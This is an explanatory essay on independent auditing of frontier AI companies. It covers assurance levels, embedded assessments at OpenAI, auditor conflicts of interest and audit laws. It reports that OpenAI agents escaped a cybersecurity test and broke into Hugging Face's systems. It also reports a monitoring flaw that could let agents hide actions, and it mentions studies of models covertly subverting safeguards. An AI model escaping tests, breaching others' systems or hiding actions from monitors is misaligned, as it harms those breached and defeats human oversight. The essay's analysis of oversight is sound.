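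The study covers three tasks, two of them on tiny classifiers, and didn't test access to training data, documents or deployment records. It gives good reason to match auditors' access to the question they are investigating, but little help in deciding what an auditor of a large AI company should see.

### Four levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues ask what an auditor may conclude from a given amount of access. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of AI companies. His co-authors include staff at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess models for those companies, so some of them stand to benefit from demand for audits.

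They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion it supports | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; API access to several versions of a system, and a few internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that take great skill to bring out; any deliberate concealment |
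| AAL-2, moderate | Months; grey-box access, samples of training logs, interviews with staff in several departments | The auditor repeated the company's own tests, and the company followed its release rules | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Years; white-box access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
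| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several independent teams | The company has kept to agreed limits, even if it tried to evade them | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how far the auditor has to trust the company. At AAL-1, she largely trusts its statements, so she may catch mistakes but is unlikely to catch fraud. She assumes that the company may be trying hard to deceive her only at AAL-4. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for developers of the most capable models, and AAL-2 soon for the leading ones. In January 2026, they thought that AAL-3 was at best very difficult and that AAL-4 was not yet feasible. They roughly estimate that AAL-1 costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that the top two levels cost several million dollars a year.

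They also want each conclusion to lapse when the facts behind it change, for example when the company updates the model or its safeguards. If a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

The companies describe a more modest role for outsiders than Brundage and colleagues do, who want the auditor to choose the tests and widen the inquiry if she finds a problem. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that third-party assessments confirm its safety claims or add evidence to them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may choose when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them.

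METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was close to AAL-1. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided API access to the final model and a "railfree" version, the unedited chain of thought, and written answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR disclosed this at the top of the post, but readers can't tell whether the review changed anything.

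### Six days at OpenAI

The following month, a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation, in which three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and investigated seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

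OpenAI first offered the three researchers two days and then invited them back twice, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.) The records were so extensive that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they acknowledged had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' reports were often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, or left out key details.

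The three researchers already had more records than they could read, so access to more would not have helped much with this. They lacked time and reliable tools. Permission to run the model again would have helped more, because they could have tested their explanations of what the agents did.

One researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research were also at OpenAI that summer for a three-week pilot that began on July 21. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could study internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but that OpenAI staff accompanied them and their OpenAI laptops never left the building. The researchers found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. API access would almost certainly not have revealed it, because the flaw was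 in the monitoring system and not in a model's answers.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive passages from the summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the researchers had no right to disclose that passages had been removed. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws in the safeguards it was using, but the researchers had not checked the fixes.

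### The agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to admit independent evaluators and give them the same access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching promise. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presented the plan as part of its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls.

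| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second study, of OpenAI's monitors, still needs an agreed scope |
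| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site; a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internals of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their safeguards, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted it inside the company, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) lists code, training data and intermediate versions of models among the material Apollo may use. But Apollo may examine only the models, periods and questions that OpenAI has agreed to, and may interview only the employees OpenAI chooses.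 OpenAI can also withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, or when providing it is technically impractical.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence from its reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish something it learns from an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. According to the announcement that thezvi quotes, Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI has refused to confirm something and how redactions limit its conclusions. This is an improvement on the summer pilot because readers will know that evidence is missing, even though they can't judge it for themselves.

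In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says it will review how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). This review could matter more than another set of tests, because outsiders have to rely on the company's own results for most models. But thezvi reports that Transluce can't share results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public won't see its findings on the systems they have the least opportunity to examine.

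NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had offered. thezvi points out that the four assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of them will check whether the company keeps its own safety commitments. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's study is narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

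Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also called the terms a retreat from Altman's promise. They argue that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. thezvi adds that OpenAI ostensibly fired them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration, which could make other employees reluctant to speak openly to assessors.

OpenAI says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality, and that the norms for embedded assessments are not yet settled. It said in its announcement, reported by ITPro, that the assessors will have enough evidence and context to find failures the company hasn't anticipated. AI companies also fear that evaluators could carry trade secrets to rivals, The Straits Times reports. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode considered METR's assignment extremely narrow but the four collaborations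 a reasonable first step.

Fear of leaks is a good reason to keep laptops on the premises and remove technical details from a report. It is a much weaker reason for OpenAI to choose whom the assessors interview, since the assessors have already promised confidentiality. An investigator would most want to meet employees who disagree with the company's account, whom the company has the least reason to select.

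Apollo's work is close to AAL-2 in its length and in some of its access. It is less independent, because an AAL-2 auditor would interview staff in safety, security, policy and product, and choose their own samples. METR, Transluce and Goodfire have narrower assignments, and even if all four organisations found no problems, we would learn little about the company as a whole.

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it would work on embedded evaluation with a different kind of assessor, the consultancy Accenture, which owns the AI company Faculty. The two companies have also had a commercial partnership since 2025 to bring Anthropic's Claude models to businesses. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep assurance strictly separate from consulting and to avoid depending on any one client, so Anthropic and Accenture need to disclose carefully who does the evaluation and what other work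 they do together.

### When the company chooses its auditor

An audit can do harm if it reassures people falsely. An auditor hired by the company she audits knows she may lose the next contract if her report is harsh, even if her fee for this one doesn't depend on the result. Brundage and colleagues accept this argument and point to recurring problems in other industries that let companies choose their auditors.

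The best evidence comes from pollution audits. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues report a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired and paid the firms that measured their emissions. Under this system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when true levels were higher. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people recheck some measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a factory falsely as compliant, and the factories reduced their pollution.

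The experiment suggests that the problem lies in how companies choose and pay auditors, and that others can fix it. It changed several things at once, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Its audits were also easier to check than AI audits, because anyone with the right instrument can remeasure the emissions from a chimney. There is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its developer, so a second auditor who disagreed with the first would not prove the first wrong.

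Brundage and colleagues propose similar reforms. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, wait before moving to or from a company they audit, and answer to a body that can withdraw their accreditation. At AAL-3 and above, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. They also warn against rules that exclude too many people, because many experts on advanced AI own shares in AI companies. They would bar shareholders from leading an audit but let them contribute if they disclose their holdings.

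An assessor who takes no fee can still depend on the audited company for access. OpenAI invited the Hugging Face investigators back twice but did not have to. It also selected all four organisations in the November programme. The dependence is clearest for Goodfire, whose findings go mainly to OpenAI. thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned OpenAI down.

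Some of these problems have technical solutions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that in a pilot by AVERI and Google, Google could not see the evaluator's test prompts, so it couldn't train a model to do well on them. But a company using this method could still choose a lenient auditor or restrict what the auditor publishes.

Audits by paid or invited outsiders still have value, because without them the public would have only the developer's own account. The METR and Redwood researchers found serious flaws in OpenAI's monitoring even though they worked under very restrictive terms. Their findings are good evidence that those flaws existed, but an invited auditor's report of no flaws is much weaker evidence that there are none.

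### Laws that require audits

Even when the law requires an audit, a company may find ways to avoid scrutiny. Among such laws, New York City's Local Law 144 has the longest record. It requires employers that use an automated tool to have it audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that the tool is in use.

In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The law covers only tools that largely replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so an outsider can't tell whether an employer with missing documents broke the law or wasn't covered by it.

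Enforcement was also weak. The city agency responsible reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The New York State Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to their December 2025 report.

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 people with experience of New York City's Local Law 144. They found that auditors struggled to get data from employers and software vendors, and disagreed about who counted as an independent auditor. The law sets no passing score, so an employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.50 has met its duty to audit, although it may face a claim under other discrimination laws.

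Newer laws apply to the developers of AI models:

| Law or proposal | What it asks for | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent compliance audits of frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, with published summaries | Signed July 6, 2026; audits required from January 1, 2028 |
| California SB 53 | Reports of "critical safety incidents" | Signed September 2025 |
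| California SB 1119 | Safeguards for children who use companion chatbots | Signed September 10, 2026 |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Free access for external evaluators to models that could pose systemic risks | A guide to compliance with the AI Act |
| US FRONTIER Act | Audits of frontier AI companies | Introduced in the House on July 23, 2026 |

The Illinois law comes closest to what Brundage and colleagues want, and AVERI supported it. But developers will commission their own audits, so the conflict of interest remains. Compliance audits check whether a company has met its obligations, so they may reveal little about how a model behaves unless those obligations concern behaviour.

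California's SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. Goyal and colleagues explain that the law defines a critical incident as one involving death, injury or catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and the agents had escaped from an evaluation. They cite SB 1119 as part of a wider move towards compulsory audits and related assessments.

The EU code addresses the cost of access but doesn't provide for a full audit. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that some people read the code and the AI Act together as implying a need for independent auditors. The article overstates the Act by describing an external assessment as compulsory for high-risk uses such as loan underwriting. The provider of a credit-scoring system can normally carry out that assessment itself, so the regulator in the lending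 example could not count on an outsider having tested the model.

The FRONTIER Act would create a national requirement in the United States, but Goyal and colleagues still described it as a proposal in late November 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on January 3, 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.
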